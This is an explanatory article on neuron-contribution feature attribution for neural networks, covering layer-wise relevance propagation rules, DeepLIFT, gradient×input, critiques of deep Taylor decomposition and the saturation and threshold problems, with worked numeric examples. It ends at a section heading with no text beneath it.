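# Neuron-contribution methods for feature attribution: relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and their pitfalls

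## What it means for a neuron to contribute to a prediction

Feature attribution divides the credit for one prediction of a machine-learning model among the features of its input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Each feature receives an attribution score, which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Neuron-contribution methods do this for neural networks by working backwards from the output. They divide the output among the neurons that produced it, then divide each neuron's score among the neurons that fed it, and so on until every input feature has a score. The best known are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, and DeepLIFT, from 2016.

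These methods explain a trained network without changing it. Such explanations are useful partly because a network can reach high accuracy by exploiting artefacts in the data, which the accuracy figure alone will not reveal (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*). Scientists also use the scores to learn about their own subject, for example which stretches of a DNA sequence a model relies on.

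### Neurons, layers and logits

An artificial neuron is a short formula. It multiplies each of its inputs x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the total z through a fixed function g:

z = b + Σ w_i x_i, a = g(z)

The result a is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. If g left z unchanged, the neuron would be an ordinary linear regression (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020, *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*). In practice g is nonlinear. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

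A network arranges neurons in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Running an input through all the layers is called a forward pass. The last layer produces logits, which are raw scores of any size. A classifier produces one logit for each class, and a language model produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A softmax or sigmoid function then turns the logits into probabilities.

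Attribution methods mostly explain the logit rather than the probability. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows why with a small example in which the logit is x_1 + x_2 and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. When both inputs are zero, the probability is 0.5. When x_1 = 100 and x_2 = 0, it is practically 1, and x_1 gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. If x_2 is also 100, the probability barely changes, but the two inputs now share that rise, so the score of x_1 drops to 0.25 even though its value and weight have not changed. On the logit, x_1 contributes 100 in both cases.

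### Where the answer is exact, and where it stops being so

In a linear model, y = b + Σ w_i x_i, there is little dispute that each input x_i contributes w_i x_i. For example, if y = 1 + 2x_1 − 3x_2, with x_1 = 4 and x_2 = 1, then y = 1 + 8 − 3 = 6. Setting x_1 to zero lowers y by 8, and setting x_2 to zero raises y by 3, regardless of the other input's value. The contributions are therefore 8 and −3. They add up to 5, the difference between the output of 6 and the output of 1 that the model gives when both inputs are zero.

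That all-zero input is the baseline, or reference, with which we compare the actual input. A contribution is always relative to some baseline. If the baseline had been x_1 = 3, the first contribution would have been 2.

With even a single ReLU, additive scores may be unable to match both the effect of setting each input to zero alone and the effect of setting them to zero together. Consider a neuron h = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) with both inputs at 1, so that h = 1. Setting x_1, x_2 or both to zero reduces h by 1. To match these effects, the scores would have to satisfy r_1 = 1, r_2 = 1 and r_1 + r_2 = 1, which is impossible. One can split the credit equally or give all of it to whichever input is switched from 0 to 1 last, but either choice is a convention that the network does not determine.

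Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved a general version in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For the methods they studied, which include forms of LRP and DeepLIFT, the model must behave linearly for the scores of every set of features, whatever its size, to add up to the change in output from removing that set. This is because one number per feature cannot represent interactions between features. When the model does behave linearly, all the methods give identical scores. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that anyone who publishes scores should state the assumptions with them.

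### Sensitivity and attribution

Attribution divides the output a network actually produced among its input features. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, which is how the output would change if a feature changed slightly.

Sensitivity and contribution differ even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues use a forecast of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the sums in two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put in the second investment. Suppose the person holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The capital will be $115,000, with $105,000 from the first investment and $10,000 from the second, so the first contributes far more despite its much smaller sensitivity. (The paper misprints the second investment's contribution as $1,000, but its own total requires $10,000.)

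Montavon and colleagues make the same point with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity scores show what would make the image more or less a car, which is different from what makes it a car. Bach, Binder and colleagues had already objected in the original LRP paper, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), that a function's slope at a point has no direct relation to its value there.

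Sarpong and Commey warn that an attribution score describes a model relative to a chosen baseline. It can be used to predict the effect of an intervention in the world only under further assumptions about how the data were generated, which authors rarely state.

### Removal, gradients and gradient×input

The most direct way to score a feature is to remove it and run the network again. Leave-one-out does this for one feature at a time, and the score is the original output minus the new one. An image network cannot run with pixels missing, so something must replace them, often zeros or a grey patch. The scores also depend on how much is removed at once. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the scores concentrated on the main subject only for the larger squares.

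By itself, the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. It is the list of derivatives ∂y/∂x_i, each giving the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in that feature. Software computes them all in one backward pass using backpropagation, which is also used in training. The pass starts at the output with a derivative of 1 and moves back one layer at a time. The derivative for a neuron is a sum over the neurons it feeds. Each term is the product of the derivative already found for the fed neuron, the connecting weight, and the slope of the fed neuron's nonlinearity. For a ReLU, that slope is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative.

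Gradient×input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, x_i · ∂y/∂x_i. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it in the 2016 paper as a first-order (straight-line) approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero. In a linear model it equals w_i x_i and is exact. Montavon and colleagues show that the scores also add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases, because doubling the input doubles the output. With biases, the scores can add up to something else. For the neuron ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) above, both derivatives are 1, so each input scores 1 and the total is 2, but the output is 1 because of the bias of −1.

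### Sharing the output layer by layer

Neuron-contribution methods work one neuron at a time. Dividing the output of a whole network is hard, but a single neuron adds up a few terms, so a method can divide the neuron's score in proportion to them.

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2), and the output y = 2h_1 − h_2. For x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1, the activations are h_1 = 3 and h_2 = 1, so y = 6 − 1 = 5.

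- The output is a plain sum, so h_1 gets a score of 6 and h_2 gets −1.
- The total inside h_1 is 2 + 1. Its score of 6 divides in the same ratio, 4 to x_1 and 2 to x_2.
- The total inside h_2 is 2 − 1 = 1. Its score of −1 divides into −2 for x_1 and +1 for x_2.
- Adding up what each input has received gives 2 for x_1 and 3 for x_2, which together make 5.

In the third step, the contribution of x_2 through h_2 is +1 because x_2 reduces h_2, and h_2 reduces the output.

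R_k is the score of neuron k, and R_(j←k) is the part of it that goes to neuron j in the layer below. A local rule must divide R_k into parts that add up to it, Σ_j R_(j←k) = R_k. Each lower neuron's score is the sum of the parts it receives, R_j = Σ_k R_(j←k). Montavon and colleagues compare this with current in an electrical circuit: if as much flows out of every junction as flows in, the same holds for the whole circuit. The methods differ mainly in their local rules. LRP offers several, and DeepLIFT applies its rules to the difference between a neuron's activation on the actual input and on the baseline.

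The property that the scores add up to the quantity explained is completeness. For an input x and a baseline x̄ it reads

Σ R_i = f(x) − f(x̄)

Writers on LRP call this property conservation. They aim for contributions that sum to f(x) itself, which equals the difference from the baseline output when the baseline output is zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) calls the property summation-to-delta.

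Completeness is a weak guarantee. Bach and colleagues showed this with a deliberately bad rule for a linear model, which divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the earlier example, where the terms were 8 and −3, the bias was 1 and the output was 6, this rule gives scores of about 4.36 and 1.64. They add up to 6, but x_2 gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. A better rule keeps the signs and splits the bias evenly, giving scores of 8.5 and −2.5, which also add up to 6.

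A complete set of scores also doesn't have to match the effect of removing each input. In the two-neuron network, setting either x_1 or x_2 to zero lowers y from 5 to 2. Leave-one-out therefore gives each input a score of 3, while the backward division gives x_1 a score of 2 and x_2 a score of 3.

### One backward pass against many forward passes

Removal is direct, but it isn't always used, mainly because it takes so much computation. Leave-one-out needs a separate forward pass for every feature, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. A neuron-contribution method needs one forward pass to record the activations and one backward pass to share out the score, however many features there are. Some variants repeat these passes, but the number of repeats does not depend on the number of features. Ancona and colleagues cite removal methods that can take hours for a single image.

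The same arithmetic applies inside a network. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains that doing this for M components takes M forward passes, each of which takes a lot of compute when the text is long, while a backward method covers all M in one pass.

Exact leave-one-out on a prompt of n tokens takes n runs of the model. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give an algorithm that estimates all n values with a number of runs that depends on the acceptable error and not on n. The algorithm uses backpropagation, which increases the computation per run by only a constant factor. Its guarantee rests on a stability assumption, roughly that the higher-order terms in the model's response to fading tokens out shrink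 fast enough. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

Scores from a backward pass are faster to compute than leave-one-out scores but harder to interpret. A leave-one-out score is a change in the output that anyone can measure again, while Ancona and colleagues concede that backward-pass scores are hard to relate directly to any such change.

### From connection weights to DeepLIFT

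Reading contributions off a network's connections is an older idea than deep learning. In 1991 G. D. Garson published a method for networks with one hidden layer. As Mendez and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies the weight from an input to a hidden neuron by the weight from that neuron to the output, drops the sign, divides by the total for that hidden neuron, and adds up the resulting shares over all hidden neurons. In the two-neuron network above, each input gets half of h_1 and half of h_2, so the two inputs are rated equally important. This rating is the same for every possible input because the calculation uses only weights. Garson's original scores ran from zero to one, according to the RDocumentation entry on the method, so they could not show whether a variable raised or lowered the output.

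A later alternative, the connection weight approach, keeps the signs and adds the products, which gives 1 for x_1 and 3 for x_2. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* tested such methods on simulated data, where the true ranking of the variables was known. The connection weight approach reached an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the others reached between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's method did worst, although ecologists used it most. But signed weights still describe the model as a whole rather than its prediction for a particular input. When x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 2, the neuron h_2 is at zero and the output is 2x_1 + 2x_2, so the coefficients are both 2 instead of 1 and 3.

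Explaining one prediction requires the activations for that input. Montavon and colleagues credit Landecker and colleagues with an early propagation method of this kind, for hierarchical networks. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in July 2015 and applied it to a ready-made image network with 15 layers and 1,000 categories, and to an older type of image classifier that is not a neural network. They defined LRP as a set of constraints, chiefly conservation, which many rules can satisfy. The first DeepLIFT paper followed in 2016 with the comparison against a reference. The 2017 version superseded it and added the option of treating positive and negative contributions separately.

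## Layer-wise relevance propagation

An LRP pass starts at the output neuron that the user wants to explain. It sets that neuron's relevance to the neuron's own value, f(x), and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero. If the network ends in a softmax, users remove it first, as in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*.

Suppose neuron i has activation a_i and feeds neuron j through the weight w_ij. Its contribution to j is z_ij = a_i w_ij. In the rule that Bach and colleagues use to introduce the method, i receives the same share of j's relevance as it supplied of j's total:

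R_(i←j) = (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

This is the basic rule, also known as LRP-0. The previous section used it on the two-neuron network.

If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's total, the input receives relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's own. The rule uses only weights and activations, so it also works for neurons whose output has a jump, where the derivative doesn't exist.

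### What happens to the bias

The sum a neuron computes usually includes a bias, which doesn't come from any input. Suppose a neuron has input contributions of 3 and 1 and a bias of −2, so its activation is 2. Suppose its relevance is also 2.

The formula above leaves the bias out of the denominator, so the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. Splitting the bias evenly, as in the earlier linear example, gives them 2 and 0, which also add up to 2.

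Ancona and colleagues include the bias in the denominator, as does *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023). The denominator is then 2, so the inputs get 3 and 1 and the bias keeps the remaining −2, which is called relevance absorption. The input scores now add up to 4, twice the neuron's relevance. With a bias of +2 and a relevance of 6, the inputs would again get 3 and 1, which falls short of 6. A heatmap of the scores doesn't reveal the discrepancy, so it is worth comparing their sum with f(x). Koenen and Wright point out that DeepLIFT avoids absorption because subtracting the baseline activation from the actual one cancels the bias.

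### One neuron under five rules

The basic rule can produce very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a neuron has no bias and its two inputs contribute 6 and −5.9, the total is 0.1. If the neuron's relevance is 1, the first input gets 6/0.1 = 60 and the second gets −5.9/0.1 = −59.

Other rules keep these numbers down. Bach and colleagues proposed the ε-rule and the αβ-rule, and Montavon and others added the γ-rule in a 2019 overview of LRP. In the table, z⁺ is the positive part of a contribution (6 and 0 here) and z⁻ is the size of its negative part (0 and 5.9).

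| Rule | Share of input i | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | z_i / Σ z_k | 60 | −59 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.1 | z_i / (Σ z_k + ε · sign(Σ z_k)) | 30 | −29.5 | 0.5 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | (z_i + γz_i⁺) / Σ (z_k + γz_k⁺) | 4.69 | −3.69 | 1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | αz_i⁺ / Σ z_k⁺ − βz_i⁻ / Σ z_k⁻ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive-only | z_i⁺ / Σ z_k⁺ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total. Here ε is as large as the total, so it doubles the denominator and absorbs half of the relevance. For a neuron with a total of 10, the same ε would absorb only about 1%. The rule therefore reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose contributions almost cancel and barely affects the others.

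The γ-rule increases the positive contributions before dividing by the total. With γ = 0.25, the positive contribution of 6 becomes 1.25 × 6 = 7.5 and the total becomes 7.5 − 5.9 = 1.6, so the scores are 7.5/1.6 and −5.9/1.6. Setting γ = 0 gives the basic rule. With γ = 10 the scores are about 1.10 and −0.10, and as γ grows further they approach those of the positive-only rule.

The αβ-rule distributes a neuron's relevance separately over its positive and negative contributions. Users choose α and β so that α − β = 1, which keeps the sum equal to the neuron's relevance. However, the rule ignores the relative size of the positive and negative totals. For a neuron with relevance 1 and contributions of 6 and −0.1, the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives 2 and −1, whereas the basic rule gives about 1.02 and −0.02. A neuron with no negative contributions needs separate treatment, because the β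 term vanishes and the inputs receive α times the neuron's relevance in total.

The positive-only rule, or z⁺-rule, is the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. It assigns no relevance to the second input, although that input almost reduced the neuron's output to zero. Its heatmaps have no negative scores and look clean, but over many layers the rule can lose the information about which class the user asked about.

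### Why the basic rule equals gradient×input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule with the bias in the denominator gives exactly the same scores as gradient×input, which can be proved using only the chain rule. Ancona and colleagues credit this observation to 2016 work by Shrikumar and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues.

Let δ_j be the derivative of the output with respect to the activation of neuron j. We want to show that R_j = a_j δ_j for every neuron in the network.

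- At the output, the relevance is f(x) and the derivative of the output with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds. The output neuron has no ReLU, so its activation equals its total.
- Now suppose the claim holds for every neuron j in some layer. If z_j, the total including the bias, is positive, then a_j = z_j and so R_j = z_j δ_j. The part that goes to input i is (a_i w_ij / z_j) · z_j δ_j = a_i w_ij δ_j. The total has cancelled.
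- If z_j is zero or negative, the activation is zero. The neuron has no relevance and passes nothing down. The ReLU's slope is also zero there, so no derivative flows through the neuron either.
- Adding up over the active neurons gives R_i = a_i Σ_j w_ij δ_j. By the chain rule that sum is δ_i, so R_i = a_i δ_i and the claim holds one layer further down.

At the input layer this becomes R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, which is gradient×input. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the derivatives are 1 and 3 and the inputs are 2 and 1, so gradient×input gives scores of 2 and 3, the same scores we found by dividing relevance layer by layer.

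The proof also explains the scores of 60 and −59. A hidden neuron with an activation of 0.1 and a relevance of 1 must have a derivative of 10, so the scores are 6 × 10 and −5.9 × 10. They are large because two large contributions oppose each other at a neuron whose activation strongly affects the output. The small denominator isn't really the cause, since the relevance shrinks with it. If the second contribution changed to −5.95, the total and the relevance would both halve, and the scores would be 60 and −59.5.

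The ε-rule departs from the equivalence mainly at barely active neurons. It multiplies the derivative passing through a positive neuron by z_j/(z_j + ε), which is close to 1 when z_j is much larger than ε. Ancona and colleagues show how to implement the rule in a few lines of code by overriding the slope of each nonlinearity during ordinary backpropagation. The γ-, αβ- and positive-only rules break the equivalence because they change how a neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs. Leaving a nonzero bias out of the denominator also breaks it.

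The ε-rule can also differ from the gradient when a network uses a nonlinearity other than the ReLU. Ancona and colleagues prove that, with a negligible ε, the rule is equivalent to backpropagation with the ratio g(z)/z in place of the slope of the nonlinearity g. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For the hyperbolic tangent at z = 2, the ratio is about 0.48 and the slope about 0.07, so LRP passes back much more than the gradient does. For a sigmoid at z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50 and the slope 0.25. They found that the ε-rule failed to give meaningful scores on networks with sigmoids or softplus units (a smooth version of the ReLU) because a few features received nearly all the credit, and they suspect that this ratio is the cause.

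### Different rules at different depths

Many users apply one rule to some layers and another to the rest. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explains classifiers of tissue images using the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the final, fully connected layer, where each neuron receives input from the whole layer below. It uses the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, where each neuron receives input from a small patch.

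Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe two other ways to combine the rules. Kohlbrenner et al. (2020) used the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected ones, and found that the heatmap then changed with the class. The 2019 overview combined the basic, ε- and γ-rules, citing entangled activations, spurious variations and the spreading of relevance, which Sixt and Landgraf find vague as reasons.

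The overview also advises users to inspect the layers of their network and to ask the human which explanation is easiest to understand. Ease of understanding is a reasonable basis for choosing a display, but an easily understood explanation can still be wrong about the network. The choice of rule can turn a score of −59 into 0, so it should ideally have a stronger justification.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

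Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to provide one. The journal version appeared in 2017. They start from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line (or, with several inputs, a plane). As the point they choose a root point x̃, an input similar to x at which the output is zero. Then

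f(x) ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

and each term is the relevance of one input. If f detects buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and everything else unchanged.

Searching for such a root for a whole network is slow and may fail. Tiny changes to an image can also alter the output drastically, so the nearest root may differ from x in ways that are meaningless to a person. Montavon and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to one neuron at a time.

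For a single active ReLU neuron the expansion is exact. Starting from the actual input, move in some direction v until the neuron's total reaches zero. The total falls in a straight line along the way, and the share of input i works out as

w_i v_i / Σ_k w_k v_k

The direction v determines the rule. For example, suppose the neuron from the table has inputs 6 and 5.9, with weights 1 and −1. Its total is x_1 − x_2, so its root points are the points where x_1 = x_2. The drop in activation from 0.1 to 0 at a root point accounts for the neuron's full relevance of 1.

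- Shrinking both inputs in proportion leads to (0, 0). This is the basic rule, with scores of 60 and −59.
- Shrinking only the input with the positive weight leads to (5.9, 5.9). This is the positive-only rule, with scores of 1 and 0.
- Shrinking both, but the one with the positive weight 1.25 times as fast in relation to its size, leads to about (5.53, 5.53). This is the γ-rule, with scores of 4.69 and −3.69.
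- Going to the nearest root leads to (5.95, 5.95). This is the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and gives 0.5 to each input.

The rules disagree because they compare the input with different alternatives. The scores of 1 and 0 come from comparing it with an input in which x_1 is slightly smaller. The scores of 60 and −59 come from comparing it with one in which both inputs are absent. Under the w²-rule, x_2 gets a positive score because it is lower in the input than at the root, and a lower x_2 increases the neuron's output.

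Montavon and colleagues choose the rule based on which input values are possible. They use the w²-rule if any real number is allowed and the positive-only rule if the inputs cannot be negative, as after a ReLU. For pixels, which have a lowest and a highest value, they introduce the z^B-rule, which measures each pixel from its lowest value if the weight is positive and from its highest if the weight is negative. A pixel with the value zero can therefore receive relevance, which it never does under gradient×input.

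Extending this to many layers requires knowing how a neuron's relevance depends on the activations below it. Montavon and colleagues show that under the positive-only rule, the relevance is the neuron's activation multiplied by a factor that comes mostly from the layers above. They treat this factor as a constant, so the derivation for one layer applies again. They also trained a small auxiliary model to predict the relevance, and its heatmaps were of similar quality. In the version without training, every layer except the first has to use the positive-only rule. The theory requires biases to be zero or negative, so in ready-made networks they treat positive biases as extra neurons that can receive relevance.

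They tested the rules on images of two handwritten digits side by side, where the network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Squared derivatives put considerable relevance on the empty border, while the relevance from the z^B-rule covered the correct digit. The z^B-rule's scores were also non-negative and added up to the output, but the rule guarantees both properties by construction, as would a rule that gave the whole output to the first pixel. They compared the heatmaps largely by eye.

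### The objection to deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf object mainly to the step from one neuron to many layers. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and its gradient is constant within each one. A first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. These regions can be tiny, since their number grows exponentially with depth in the worst case. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer, which was done partly to make root points easier to find, doesn't enlarge the area in which a valid root point can lie, and the propagation rules don't keep the root points inside that area.

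Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a network of three layers with ten neurons each, using 1,000 random inputs. For the γ-rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, where the theory requires 100%. At 13.85% of the root points, the network's output was the same as at the original input, so those points cannot explain the output. None of the rules they tested reached 100%. The network was untrained, with random weights, so the result is a valid counterexample but does not show how often the problem occurs in trained networks. They expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks.

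Requiring non-positive biases doesn't help either. This requirement was meant to guarantee that the all-zero input is a root point. The neuron max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1) is zero at that point but also flat, so an expansion there gives every input a score of zero.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that, even with valid root points, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by x − x̃ if the root points stay fixed while the activations vary slightly. With an all-zero root, this is gradient×input again, although the method was meant to be more stable than the gradient. If the root points instead move with the activations, the relevance contains an additional term for how they move. The theory places almost no restriction on that term, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

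The single neuron above illustrates some of this freedom. The point (6.7, 6.7) is also a root, and it gives scores of −7 and 8, which reverse the roles of the two inputs. If the inputs can take any value, each pair of scores that adds up to 1 corresponds to a different root point. Requiring non-negative scores excludes −7 and 8 but still allows any split between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the linear regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each further layer would then add a higher-order derivative, with unclear consequences. They do not see a way to repair the theory of deep Taylor decomposition. They contrast it with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Shapley values are the only method that satisfies a particular set of four axioms, and deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

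The rules' arithmetic and conservation properties still hold, since they never depended on Taylor's theorem. The derivation for a single neuron is also still correct, and it shows what comparison a rule makes. But it doesn't show which comparison is right, and in a deep network it doesn't guarantee that the scores describe the function the network computes. Citing deep Taylor decomposition is therefore not evidence that a particular heatmap is reliable.

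### Attribution as a game played backwards

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives some of the same rules without root points. It builds on Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's 2025 proof that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a game between two players who move through the network from output to input.

The paper defines a Stopping Game, in which a position consists of a neuron and the player whose turn it is. That player either stops or continues to the layer below, where the next neuron is selected at random in proportion to the size of the weights. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. Players who play optimally continue at active neurons and stop at inactive ones. The number of times play reaches a given input is counted separately for each player, with each path weighted. The first theorem states that the difference between the two counts is the gradient of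 the output with respect to that input.

In the second game, the Routing Game, the players choose the next neuron themselves. Positive and negative contributions form two streams, and the players receive a bonus, scaled by a temperature τ, for keeping their choices random. At τ = 1, the best policy is to choose each input with a probability proportional to its contribution. If the positive contributions are 4 and 2, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. At τ = 0.5, the contributions are squared to 16 and 4, so the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2.

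The second theorem is that at τ = 1, the αβ-rule's score in a ReLU network equals f(x) times the difference between the two counts. Deep Taylor decomposition had covered just the positive-only case of the αβ-rule.

In the game, a path can end at the bias or at ε, which absorb the weight of the paths that never reach the input. If a neuron has contributions of 4 and 2, no bias and ε = 0.5, a path in the positive stream ends there with a probability of 0.5/6.5, or about 8%.

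These proofs show that two calculations give the same result, not that the αβ-rule is the correct way to divide an output. The proportional choice follows from setting τ to 1, and the user still chooses the weights α and β for the two streams. The relative size of the positive and negative sides therefore still doesn't affect how the rule divides relevance between them. The paper acknowledges that a network's architecture does not single out one game and that other games may be informative too. This is a more modest claim than the one for deep Taylor decomposition, and it doesn't depend on the approximations that Sixt and Landgraf criticised.

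The game is useful for designing new rules because changing the game changes the backward pass. For example, lowering the temperature concentrates the scores on the strongest paths. The paper tests such variants on images with the object outlined by hand, measuring how well the scores fall within the outline. On the image network VGG-16, the best variant scored 0.685, against 0.613 for the ε-rule. On ResNet-50, it only slightly outscored the γ-rule, by 0.719 to 0.711. The existing LRP rules did better on both networks in a second test, which altered the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the output fell. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the unmodified αβ-rule scored only 0.509 and the tuned variant 0.711, so the improvement comes from the modifications and not from the rule that the theorem covers.

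The paper also compares the paths themselves, which contain more information than the final scores. Replacing the trained weights with random ones, one layer after another, changed the distribution of paths sharply from the first layer on. The heatmaps changed less, so two very different calculations can produce similar heatmaps. With all of ViT-B/16's weights random, the αβ-rule's heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 (in absolute value) with the originals, the highest of any method tested.

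## Saturation and thresholds

A network can depend on an input and still have a zero derivative with respect to it. This happens under saturation, when the output has levelled off and a small change in the input no longer moves it. In the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one hidden neuron:

h = ReLU(1 − i_1 − i_2), y = 1 − h

If neither input is negative, y equals i_1 + i_2 until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums. With both inputs at 0, h = 1 and y = 0. With both at 1, the total inside h is −1, so h = 0 and y = 1. The inputs have raised the output from 0 to 1, but four common methods assign each of them a contribution of zero.

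| Method | Score of i_1 | Score of i_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient×input | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Basic LRP | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is zero because the ReLU is off. Raising h would lower y, but h stays at zero as long as i_1 + i_2 is above 1, so the derivative of h with respect to each input is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input values still gives zero.

In leave-one-out, setting i_1 to zero changes the total inside h to 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so h stays at 0 and y stays at 1. Setting only i_2 to zero gives the same result. Setting both to zero lowers y from 1 to 0.

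LRP starts with a relevance of 1 at the output. The output is the sum of a bias of 1 and a contribution of −1 × 0 = 0 from h, so the bias gets all the relevance and h has none to pass to the inputs. (A version that leaves the bias out of the denominator has to divide 0 by 0.) LRP credits a neuron in proportion to its activation, but h affects this output by being 0 instead of 1. DeepLIFT compares h with its value at the all-zero baseline and gives each input 0.5.

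### Flatness and redundancy

The gradient and leave-one-out both fail here by giving zero. The gradient is zero because the function is flat around the input, while leave-one-out gives zero because either input alone is enough to produce the full output. Flatness and this kind of redundancy can each occur without the other.

Suppose i_1 = 2 and i_2 = 0. The network is then 1 − ReLU(1 − i_1), which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses as its example of a failing gradient. The function is flat at i_1 = 2, so the gradient is still zero. But leave-one-out correctly gives i_1 a score of 1, because removing it lowers y from 1 to 0. The change is large enough to leave the flat region, and i_2 is zero, so it does not make up for the loss.

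A network that outputs the larger of its two inputs has no flat region. When i_1 = 1 and i_2 = 0.9, gradient×input gives them scores of 1 and 0. Leave-one-out gives them 0.1 and 0, although removing both inputs lowers the output by 1.

Larger steps can get past flat regions, but detecting redundant features requires removing them together. The computation this takes grows quickly, since 20 features already have more than a million subsets.

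Leave-one-out can also overstate the combined effect of features. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) points out that removing a feature may have a small or a large effect, depending on whether the network needs just one of several features or all of them. The neuron ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) from the first section needs both of its inputs, and its leave-one-out scores add up to twice the effect of removing both, whereas in the saturating network the scores add up to 0.

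Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several LSTMs (networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time) by hand so that the correct explanation was known in advance. One detects whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an *a* with a *b* somewhere after it. In the string *aacb*, leave-one-out gave both *a*'s a score of zero, because when either is removed, the other still forms a pair with the *b*.

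Redundancy also arises in training. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort numbers and removed internal components that had large gradients but seemed unimportant when removed one at a time. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye's description of this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict overstates the interaction, because it compares the joint loss with the average individual loss rather than with the sum of the individual losses. Redundancy doesn't always make a gradient vanish, since these components had large gradients with respect to the weights.

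### The threshold problem

Saturation hides an input that the network used, while a threshold can give a large score to an input that has barely had an effect. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the threshold problem with a single neuron, ReLU(x − 10), which outputs zero until x exceeds 10.

| x | Output | Gradient×input, x | Gradient×input, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | −10 |
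| 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

Between the first two rows, the output rises by 0.01 and the score of x rises by 10.01. The slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and gradient×input extends the new slope back to x = 0. The extended line reaches −10 there, but the neuron's actual output is 0.

Basic LRP gives the same scores as gradient×input if the denominator includes the bias. If the denominator omits the bias, x gets a score of 0.01, as in DeepLIFT.

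Shrikumar and colleagues found this effect in a network they had trained to detect motifs in simulated DNA. Motifs are short patterns of letters to which particular proteins bind. For each candidate stretch of DNA, they compared the attribution score with the log-odds, a measure of how much better the stretch fits the motif than it fits random background DNA. The gradient×input scores jumped at a log-odds of about 7 and differed little between matches above that point, so a weak match just past the threshold could score about as high as a strong one.

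### Hidden units, the final layer and attention

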